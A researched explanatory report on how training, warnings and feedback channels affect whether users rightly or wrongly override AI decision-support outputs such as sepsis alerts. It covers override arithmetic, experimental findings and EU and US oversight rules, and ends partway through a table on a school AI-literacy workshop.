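# How user training and feedback channels affect the overriding of AI decision support

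## What an override is and when it helps

Decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to flag patients whose condition may worsen, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and welfare offices and firms to sort cases and applicants. An override is a decision that departs from the system's output. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes the central promise of keeping a person in the process as correcting the system's errors by overriding its wrong recommendations, but adds that in practice people often follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Organisations try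 to address this problem with training and with channels through which users can report problems. Judging whether these work requires knowing which overrides help and which do harm.

An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a typical case. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals run inside the American company Epic's electronic patient record, estimates each patient's risk and raises an alert when the risk is high. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to order tests and start antibiotics or to continue as before. Independent researchers found that the model caught 33% of patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity) and that 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it (its positive predictive value), according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's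 alerts in 2023, which *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, has a better record. The same intensive-care review describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so some of that gap may come from differences between the patients. Even so, dismissing an alert can spare a patient needless antibiotics or delay treatment until it no longer works.

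### Terms

The hospital in this example is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. The company that builds or sells the system is the provider. In the European Union, Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, notes that the people responsible for oversight need the authority and the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

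A deployer can prepare staff with AI literacy training, which teaches generally what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to judge their output. It can also use failure exposure, in which users see real or planted errors in the system's output and learn that they are errors. Refresher training repeats the teaching on a schedule or after an event such as a model update.

One argument for repeating training is drift, a change in a model's accuracy after deployment because the cases, the data or the practice around it have changed. Users may not notice it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment with 48 participants in which only 12.5% reported noticing that the system was becoming less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked them directly about changes. Users who do notice something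 need a formal feedback channel, a named route for reporting problems to someone who must review them and can act.

### Four outcomes

In a yes/no task the output is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | User follows the output | User overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Correct decision | Detrimental override, wrong decision |
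| **Output wrong** | Over-reliance, wrong decision | Corrective override, correct decision |

An override is corrective if the output was wrong and detrimental if the output was correct. Over-reliance means following wrong outputs. Under-reliance means rejecting correct ones, so every detrimental override is a case of under-reliance.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. It can produce errors of commission, where a user acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a user fails to act because the system gave no warning. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* traces both to people treating the output as more authoritative than the other evidence they have. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is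 observable behaviour. They give the example of a judge who distrusts a risk score after a bad experience but still bases the sentence on it, either because there is no alternative or to pass on responsibility. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a count of the four outcomes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. About 64% of their decisions were correct, 11 percentage points below what they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

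### The arithmetic of a yes/no task

Three quantities describe the situation. Let p be the accuracy of the model, h the share of its wrong outputs that the user overrides, and f the share of its right outputs that the user overrides. Right outputs make up a share p of all cases, so detrimental overrides come to pf. Wrong outputs make up 1 − p, so corrective overrides come to (1 − p)h. Adding the two gives

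override rate = pf + (1 − p)h.

A final decision is correct when the user follows a right output or overrides a wrong one, hence

final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h.

If a model is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, it produces 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones. The rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| | h | f | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides | All overrides | Correct decisions |
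|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 30 | 18 | 48 | 912 |
| After training that only spreads suspicion | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 860 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 0.50 | 0.02 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 932 |

A user who never overrode the model would get 900 decisions right. Before training, the user in this example gets 12 more right than that. Both courses raise the share of errors caught from 30% to 50%, so they would score equally well on a test made up only of the model's mistakes. But the course that makes the user more suspicious of all outputs leaves them with 40 fewer correct decisions than the model alone, because they also override more of the 900 outputs that were right.

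The override rate is no better a measure, since it rises in both cases. Final accuracy alone is also not enough to show how a course affected its students. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is 70% accurate and users follow half its outputs at random, which gives them 50% accuracy. One intervention makes them follow only 30% of outputs, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and every override they make is a mistake. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, and trials of training need to do the same.

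When does extra suspicion pay? Suppose a course raises h by Δh and f by Δf. Final accuracy changes by (1 − p)Δh − pΔf, which is positive only if

Δh / Δf > p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.90 the right-hand side is 9. The rise in h has to be more than nine times the rise in f, because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one. In the table, the suspicious course raised h by 20 points and f by 8, a ratio of 2.5. With the same rise in h, it would have broken even if f had risen by about 2.2 points. The required ratio increases with the model's accuracy, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 99 at 99%.

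The used-car experiment shows the same trade-off in the opposite direction. Participants overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with the plainest display and 35.4% with the most detailed one, so they caught fewer errors. They also overrode less of the right advice, 22.6% instead of 32.2%. With right advice three times as common as wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the detailed display made people agree more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

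A user improves on the model only if corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones, that is, if (1 − p)h is greater than pf. If the user cannot tell right outputs from wrong, h equals f, and Schoeffer and colleagues prove that expected accuracy then never exceeds the model's. In the 1,000 cases, someone who rejected a random tenth of the outputs would end with 820 correct on average. In a small sample, such a user can still beat the model by luck. If the model is right in seven of ten decisions, and the user follows seven outputs at random and overrides the other three, the user has an 18.3% chance of beating the model.

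### Sensitivity and criterion

Training can change a user's sensitivity, which is how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, and their criterion, which is how ready they are to reject an output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Wrong outputs look more doubtful to the user on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and the user rejects any output above some threshold of doubt. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups, and the criterion is the position of the threshold.

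If doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, the two measures can be computed from h and f. The formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out in a study of when language models act, are

d' = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½(z(h) + z(f)),

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A higher d' means better discrimination. A higher c means more reluctance to override.

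Before training, the invented user has a discrimination (d') of 1.53 and a threshold for rejecting outputs (c) of 1.29. The course in discrimination raises d' to 2.05 and lowers c somewhat, to 1.03. The course in suspicion halves c to 0.64 and lowers d' to 1.28, so its students reject more readily but are slightly worse at choosing what to reject. The lower threshold accounts for most of the fall in correct decisions. If the course had changed only the threshold, a user catching half the errors would have rejected 6.3% of right outputs and made about 893 correct decisions, still fewer than before training. With d' fixed at 1.53, no threshold yields more than about 913. The untrained user is already within one decision of that maximum, and only better discrimination can raise it.

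By contrast, where people reject too much advice, encouraging them to accept more helps even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and rearrest prediction. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgment and was right, people switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. They were good at resisting bad advice mostly because they resisted advice in general. Using the formula above, those pooled rates give a d' of only about 0.4, far below that of the invented user. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit, so their c has the opposite sign to the one used here.

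These rates cover only cases in which the person and the system first disagreed, so they are hard to compare with rates from all cases. Studies count this way because, as Eckhardt and colleagues point out, when a person and a system agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the output or simply thought the same. This approach makes the studies less realistic, since many workplaces do not ask for a first decision before the advice appears, and people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a multi-step procedure, usually with such a first decision.

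A user's sensitivity can also change. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in attention, motivation and training among the reasons people miss relevant cues. Users also need a cue that helps them tell right advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, and they followed the advice more when the two agreed. The researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have raised d'.

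### Where the scheme runs out

All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs were wrong. In the used-car experiment, three independent experts judged every listing. A hospital often learns the truth late or never, and the decision can hide it. If antibiotics stop an infection early, the alert may look false afterwards, and a judge who detains a defendant against a low risk score will not find out whether that person would have offended. A log of overrides alone gives only the total pf + (1 − p)h, which is not enough to recover h and f. Even p depends on when one measures it, and a correct alert leaves little to override if the doctor has already made the diagnosis. The Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but the figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

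The formulas also treat every error as equally bad. If following a wrong output is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even ratio is p/(1 − p) divided by k. In the 1,000 cases, the suspicious course led to 20 extra corrective overrides and 72 extra detrimental ones, so it would be worth having once k exceeded 3.6. k could well be larger than that when one error is a missed case of sepsis and the other is an unnecessary blood test. Accuracy can also mislead when a condition is rare, since a model that never raised an alert would be right about almost every patient. Schoeffer and colleagues advise using measures other than plain accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other.

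With more than two options, a user can be right to override the model and still choose a wrong answer. A doctor who correctly rejects one of five suggested diagnoses has four left to choose from. If the user finds the right alternative in a share q of corrective overrides, final accuracy becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)hq, and the break-even ratio rises to p/((1 − p)q). With q at 0.6, the user would score 900 before training, no better than the model alone, and 912 rather than 932 after the course in discrimination.

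Some decisions do not fit the grid. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation, depending for instance on how urgent the case is, and that the model's task may be a small part of what the clinician is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis from the system may still prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, but an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would count it as harm. They would keep measures of reliance where these suit the task, but want researchers to interpret them in the context of the clinician's wider work and to study what follows from the decision.

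## What users need to know about a model's limitations

Providers and deployers already have, or could find out, much of the information that helps users tell right outputs from wrong ones, such as which patients the provider designed the model for, how often its alerts are false, and which cases it handles badly. A general lecture on machine learning does not cover any of this. Training for a particular tool should cover the facts that could change what a user does with an output, and there are fairly few of them.

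| What users need to know | Override decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Intended use and excluded cases | Whether to disregard the output altogether, however plausible it looks |
| Error rates at the threshold in use, in the user's own setting | How much further evidence to seek before following an alert, or before relying on the lack of one |
| Subgroups and kinds of case in which the model does worse | Which outputs to check most carefully |
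| Information that the user has and the model does not | Whether a fact about the case is a reason to depart from the output |
| What a score or confidence value means | How much weight a high or low value deserves |
| The model's age and the signs of drift | When to treat errors as a pattern and report them |
| Who may override, how, and with what consequences | Whether to act on a doubt |

Users need to know a model's intended use before its accuracy, because a model can be accurate for one group of patients and useless for another. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. One study used it to choose primary therapy, a decision made before treatment is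 complete. The resulting recommendations were inadequate, and a doctor could not have known this from the risk estimate alone.

Users who know which subgroups a model handles poorly can focus their checks where errors are most common. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of those errors fall in a group of 150 patients. By closely checking only that group, a user examines 15% of the cases and can find 60% of the errors. But the model is right for the other 90 patients in the group, so a user who rejected every output for the group would make 90 detrimental overrides and 60 corrective ones. Training should therefore cover which group to check and what to check.

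Users also need a list of the model's inputs. If a sepsis model receives temperature and heart rate but no nursing notes, a nurse's observation that the patient has become confused is new evidence. A blood result that arrived after the last calculation is also new evidence. A high temperature is not new evidence, because the model has already counted it. Without the list, a user can easily count the same fact twice or dismiss a good reason to override the model.

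Users can also misread a model's scores. A score of 0.8 may mean that about 80 of 100 patients with that score have the condition, in which case statisticians call it calibrated, or it may only rank patients from lower to higher risk. Developers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The AUC doesn't show whether scores are calibrated, and because it isn't tied to a particular threshold, a nurse can't use it to work out how often an alert is false. With chatbots, even the tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent and confident.

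For drift, users need to know the model's version, the period its training data cover and the date of the last local check. Users often fail to notice drift, so user training should describe concrete signs, such as a jump in the number of alerts with no change in the patients, or a run of similar errors after the laboratory replaces a device.

Finally, staff need to know whether they are allowed to override the model alone or need a colleague's agreement, where to record their reason, and how the organisation will treat an override that turns out to be mistaken. Knowing more about a risk score would not help a judge who already distrusts it but follows it anyway to pass on responsibility.

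### The same alert in two wards

Error rates need the most explanation, because users can't read what they need directly from the figures that providers publish. Providers usually publish sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag). A nurse looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the condition, which also depends on how common the condition is on the ward.

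Take a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two wards with 1,000 patients each.

| | Ward A (5% have the condition) | Ward B (20% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 160 |
| False alerts | 95 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 67% |
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 |
| Share of patients without an alert who have the condition | 1.2% | 5.3% |
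| Share of all outputs that are right | 89.5% | 88.0% |

With sensitivity s, specificity t and prevalence r (the share of patients who have the condition), the share of alerts that are right is

sr / (sr + (1 − t)(1 − r)).

The calculation is shorter in odds. An alert multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition by s/(1 − t), which is 8 for this tool. In ward A, the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. In ward B, they rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

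A user who recognised every false alert would dismiss 70% of the alerts in ward A and 33% in ward B. The higher override rate in ward A would result from its larger share of false alerts, not from staff resisting the tool. The tool's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference, because it is almost the same in both wards.

Staff in ward A should not ignore most alerts, even though only about 30% are correct. If they knew nothing else about the patients, following every alert would mean 95 needless work-ups, and dismissing every alert would mean missing 40 patients whom the tool had found. Following is better as long as a missed case is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless work-up, which for sepsis it surely is. Staff should treat an alert as a reason to examine the patient and expect the examination to contradict it more often than not. Alerts in ward B deserve more confidence,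 but one in 19 of the patients without an alert has the condition, so relying on the absence of an alert is riskier there.

The example keeps sensitivity and specificity the same in both wards. In practice they may differ too, for instance if one ward receives patients at a later and more obvious stage of illness. Similarly, the finding that 12% of Epic Sepsis Model alerts were right applies to the patients in that independent evaluation. A deployer that wants to teach staff how often alerts are false needs to measure the rate locally.

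### What clinicians and developers say is missing

In *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's general strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it for, and its point of view, much as they would get to know a colleague whose second opinion they sought.

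Interviews by Mingels and colleagues in the Netherlands in 2024 suggest that model documentation does not yet meet users' needs. They interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce AI in health care, and showed each of them three descriptions of the same model: a Model Card, the one- or two-page summary that Google created for developers; Model Facts, a version for clinicians based on the fact boxes for medicines; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers on prediction models. The participants liked parts of each but considered none sufficient.

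Clinicians wanted above all to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data, so they asked where the data came from, how many patients there were and whom the developers had excluded. They found the AUC hard to understand and wanted performance figures tied to clinical decisions. They thought the sections on limitations and misuse were too vague and too easy to overlook, and some wanted the software to warn them actively. They also wanted brief information within the clinical software, with more detail for those who look for it.

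These requests match the first half of the list above better than the second. None of the themes that Mingels and colleagues report concerns the age of the model or the authority to override it. Clinicians may consider those the hospital's responsibility, but their absence means that a deployer cannot compile a syllabus just by asking users what they want. The sample was small, all the clinicians worked in specialised centres, and the researchers stopped at a fixed number of interviews rather than continuing until new ones added nothing. The study recorded preferences and did not test whether better documentation changes anyone's decisions.

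In October 2025, 170 primary care providers at the Veterans Health Administration, the largest integrated health system in the United States, responded to a survey reported in *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care* (Vimalananda, Kragen and Leibowitz, 2026). Two thirds were using AI, mostly chat tools and decision support, but only 26.5% had received any training in it, although 88.2% called such training a priority. Only 36.5% felt confident describing possible sources of bias in an AI application.

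Only 17.2% of those contacted replied, and more than 80% of respondents considered themselves early adopters of new technology. Clinicians less interested in AI may well be less prepared. Respondents also rated their own confidence, and very few could give an accurate technical definition of AI. Being unable to define AI matters less than it seems, because a nurse can learn that seven in ten alerts on her ward are false without knowing what machine learning is.

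### Telling users that the model makes mistakes

The simplest form of user training is a one-sentence warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested several versions of such a warning in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. They classified 60 samples with an AI system's recommendations and then 25 without them. The recommendations were wrong in ten of the 60 cases, all of which had the same mix of cells, a 60 to 40 majority for one colour. The errors followed a simple pattern, and anyone who looked closely at the picture could see them.

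In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error, and one group also read a warning that AI is fallible and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but received no recommendations.

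| Group | Errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong, AI on | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2:** general warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3:** general warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

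(The figures for Experiment 2 average the two versions of the task, in which the AI either raised false alarms or missed the disease. The type of error made no reliable difference.)

The data support telling people about errors in some form, but they do not establish whether stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that it does, and the table appears to favour it, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The only significant pairwise difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the assisted phase, when uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more.

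After the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 17%. Surprisingly, the uninformed group, which made the most errors, gave the best estimate, 22% on average, while the "80% correct" group guessed 35%. This suggests that knowing how often a system fails does not help users much unless they also know where it fails.

A general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but the same warning had almost no benefit in the third while the AI was on. The warned group followed wrong advice nearly as often as the unwarned one, and both did far worse than the people who worked alone. Over all 60 samples, the two assisted groups made errors in about 6% of cases and the unassisted group in about 3%. Correct advice helped a little on samples with the opposite 40 to 60 mix, where the AI was right. Unassisted participants erred in 13% of these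 cases and assisted ones in 5% or fewer, but this benefit did not make up for the harm from wrong advice.

Vicente and Matute put more weight on the results after the AI was turned off. Unwarned participants still made more errors than those who had never used the AI, as assisted participants had in an earlier study by the same researchers, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never used it. The researchers took this as evidence that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, but the inference is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

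### When urging distrust does not help

Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger appeal in *Interacting with fallible AI*. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples or sorted real and AI-generated pictures. They did this once alone and once with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first block, then 75%, 60%, 45% and finally 90% in the blocks that followed. Everyone learned beforehand that the system was good but might make some errors. Half the participants also read that errors can be obvious to humans, that intuition is useful for spotting them, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

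The appeal hardly changed what people did. It raised the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 54.0% to 55.8%, and the share of right advice that they rejected by 0.7 points, to 14.9%. Because the advice was right in about 80% of all trials, the first increase had to be about 3.9 times the second for the appeal to break even. It was only about 2.5 times, so accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers' own analysis measured how much advice improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. By that measure, the distrust group gained slightly less from right advice, and there was no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, turned out as the researchers had expected. Peters told TRR 318, the research centre at Paderborn University that ran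 the project, that the instruction had "hardly any impact" on the use of advice.

The comparison groups may partly explain why a mild warning helped in two of Vicente and Matute's experiments when a stronger one failed here. Vicente and Matute's uninformed participants had read nothing about errors, and in the second and third experiments they had read only praise. Peters and Scharlau's control group already knew that the system could be wrong, so their study measured what exhortation adds to a warning, which may be very little.

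The tasks also differed. People working alone on the tissue samples made few mistakes, so someone who became suspicious of the advice could see the right answer in the picture. In Peters and Scharlau's first session, performance without advice was equivalent to about 68% correct for a person with no bias towards either answer, so a sceptical participant could often only replace the advice with a guess. The errors in the tissue task's advice all fell on one kind of sample, which a careful participant could learn to recognise, while Peters and Scharlau distributed theirs at random.

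All three explanations are plausible, and all suggest that a warning helps users who can check the output and find a pattern in the errors. No experiment has tested this by varying those conditions. The explanations also don't account for Vicente and Matute's third experiment, which used the same easy task and regular errors as the second and still found little benefit while the AI was on. The effect of a one-off warning may simply be small and unreliable.

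Keeping the warning on the screen may help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from the language model GPT-4o on difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and on guessing the number of beans in a jar. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got only the reasoning and had to derive the answer themselves. These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general, so people also lost the benefit of good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's choice of when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions.

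Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of studies on chatbots and other AI advisors, whose findings they relate to systems that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. General warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Citing sources worked better because it made answers easier to check, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

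The review found more promise in telling users where a system fails. Its main example is a study by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who gave people short descriptions of the kinds of case an AI system handled well or badly. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and decide when to rely on the system in three domains. Unlike a general warning, a description of failures gives users a reason to treat some outputs differently from others. But this is a single study, and most of the review's evidence comes from experiments rather than from organisations' own systems.

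A general notice for a sepsis alert might read, "This system can make mistakes. Use your clinical judgement." A more useful one, with invented figures, might read, "On this ward about seven in ten alerts are false. Many of the false ones concern patients on the first day after surgery. Examine the patient and look at the latest blood results before dismissing an alert." The second notice gives the false alert rate for the reader's own ward, a group of patients who account for many of the false alerts, and the checks to make before dismissing one. The notice also has to be true, since Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias reduced people's trust in a model that was fair, and a notice that isn't updated after the model improves could do the same.

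### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act divides the task between provider and deployer. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that create risks, the data it needs as input, how to interpret its output and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions therefore cover most of the list at the start of this section, but the provider cannot supply the prevalence of a condition in a particular ward or the hospital's rules on who may override the system.

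Article 14(4) requires the provider to deliver the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although warnings about it have had little effect in experiments. Article 26(2) obliges the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. A hospital could claim to comply by showing staff a slide that says the system is fallible, because neither article prescribes a syllabus, a number of hours or a test.

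Article 4 covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. In its original form, which has applied since February 2025, it requires providers and deployers to take measures towards a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, taking into account what staff know and the context of use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, to replace this with a duty on member states and the Commission to encourage such measures. Organisations should therefore check the amended wording rather than rely on the 2024 text. The training duty in Article 26(2) does not depend on Article 4.

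The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's report "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including many medical devices. Guidance from before the change, such as *The EU AI Act*, still gives August 2026. Hospitals may need the extra time. That guide cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

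Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to ensure that people who operate "high-impact" AI have enough training to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. It does not bind private hospitals or firms. Agencies had a year to put this and other safeguards in place. The Veterans Health Administration is part of a federal department, and the survey in which about a quarter of clinicians reported any training took place halfway through that year. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from March 2024 and could itself be replaced, so agencies need to confirm which version is in force.

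## What happens when users are taught about AI before they use it

Rules on AI literacy and oversight are based on the assumption that people who understand an AI system will make better use of its output. Testing this requires comparing taught users with untaught ones and counting how often each group rejects right and wrong outputs, which few trials do. The longest course that researchers have tested by planting errors in the AI's output was a 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan, and that trial had no untaught comparison group. Most of the studies with such a group tested much shorter lessons, often on school pupils.

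### A short text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year school students in Estonia to read one of two texts. Both began with a general introduction to ChatGPT. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, illustrated its limitations with screenshots of real errors, and gave advice on using it well. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

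Each student then worked on eight maths puzzles. ChatGPT's solution appeared below each puzzle, and the student decided whether to use it or choose from four other answers. ChatGPT's solutions were right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. ChatGPT had made the errors itself, but the researchers picked ones that looked trustworthy at first and that a critical reader could detect, such as an object weighing minus 200 grams.

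| | Longer text (19 students) | Shorter text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected (h) | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Right solutions rejected (f) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Threshold for rejecting (c) | 0.15 | 0.51 |

(The last two rows apply the formulas for d' and c to the group averages.)

The longer text raised students' rejection rate by 17.7 percentage points for right solutions, which was statistically significant, and by 7.2 points for wrong solutions, which was not. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the added mistakes outnumbered the added correct rejections, and the share of solutions that students handled correctly fell from 62.5% to 57.2%.

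The harm looks larger when measured by the students' final answers. A student who rejected a right solution could not get the puzzle right, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. Rejecting a wrong solution helped only if the student then found the right answer, which happened in 22 of 69 cases across both groups, compared with about 17 expected from guessing among the four remaining options.

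Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have reduced their use of wrong solutions. But that use did fall somewhat, and the sample was too small to show whether the fall was due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. A trial would need roughly 250 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the size they observed. The evidence that students rejected more right solutions is stronger, but it also comes from only 36 people.

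The researchers also excluded five students who read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This rule applied only to the taught group and probably removed those who had learned least, so it should have made the teaching look more effective.

Earlier experiments with short texts had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, in which a text warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Chiang and Yin as evidence that AI literacy shapes reliance.

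Chiang and Yin's 2021 text described a kind of case in which the system fails, which may have helped users choose what to check. But a fall in over-reliance could also come from users distrusting all of the system's advice. Distrust is a less likely explanation for Morrill and Noetel's result, because their participants also rejected correct advice less often. That result conflicts directly with Puppart and Aru's Estonian study. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments, but the conflict could also come from differences in the texts or tasks, or from chance.

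### A workshop with practice

A longer lesson with some practice had better results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils discussed common problems in answers, then worked in small groups on exercises unrelated to the later test. They predicted whether a prompt (the user's question or instruction to the model) would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

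Two days later, pupils in both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. The researchers had secretly left important information out of half the prompts so that the chatbot would tend to give generic or incomplete answers. They did not plant errors in the answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggested prompts rejected | 48.5% | 33.3% |
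| Good suggested prompts rejected | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

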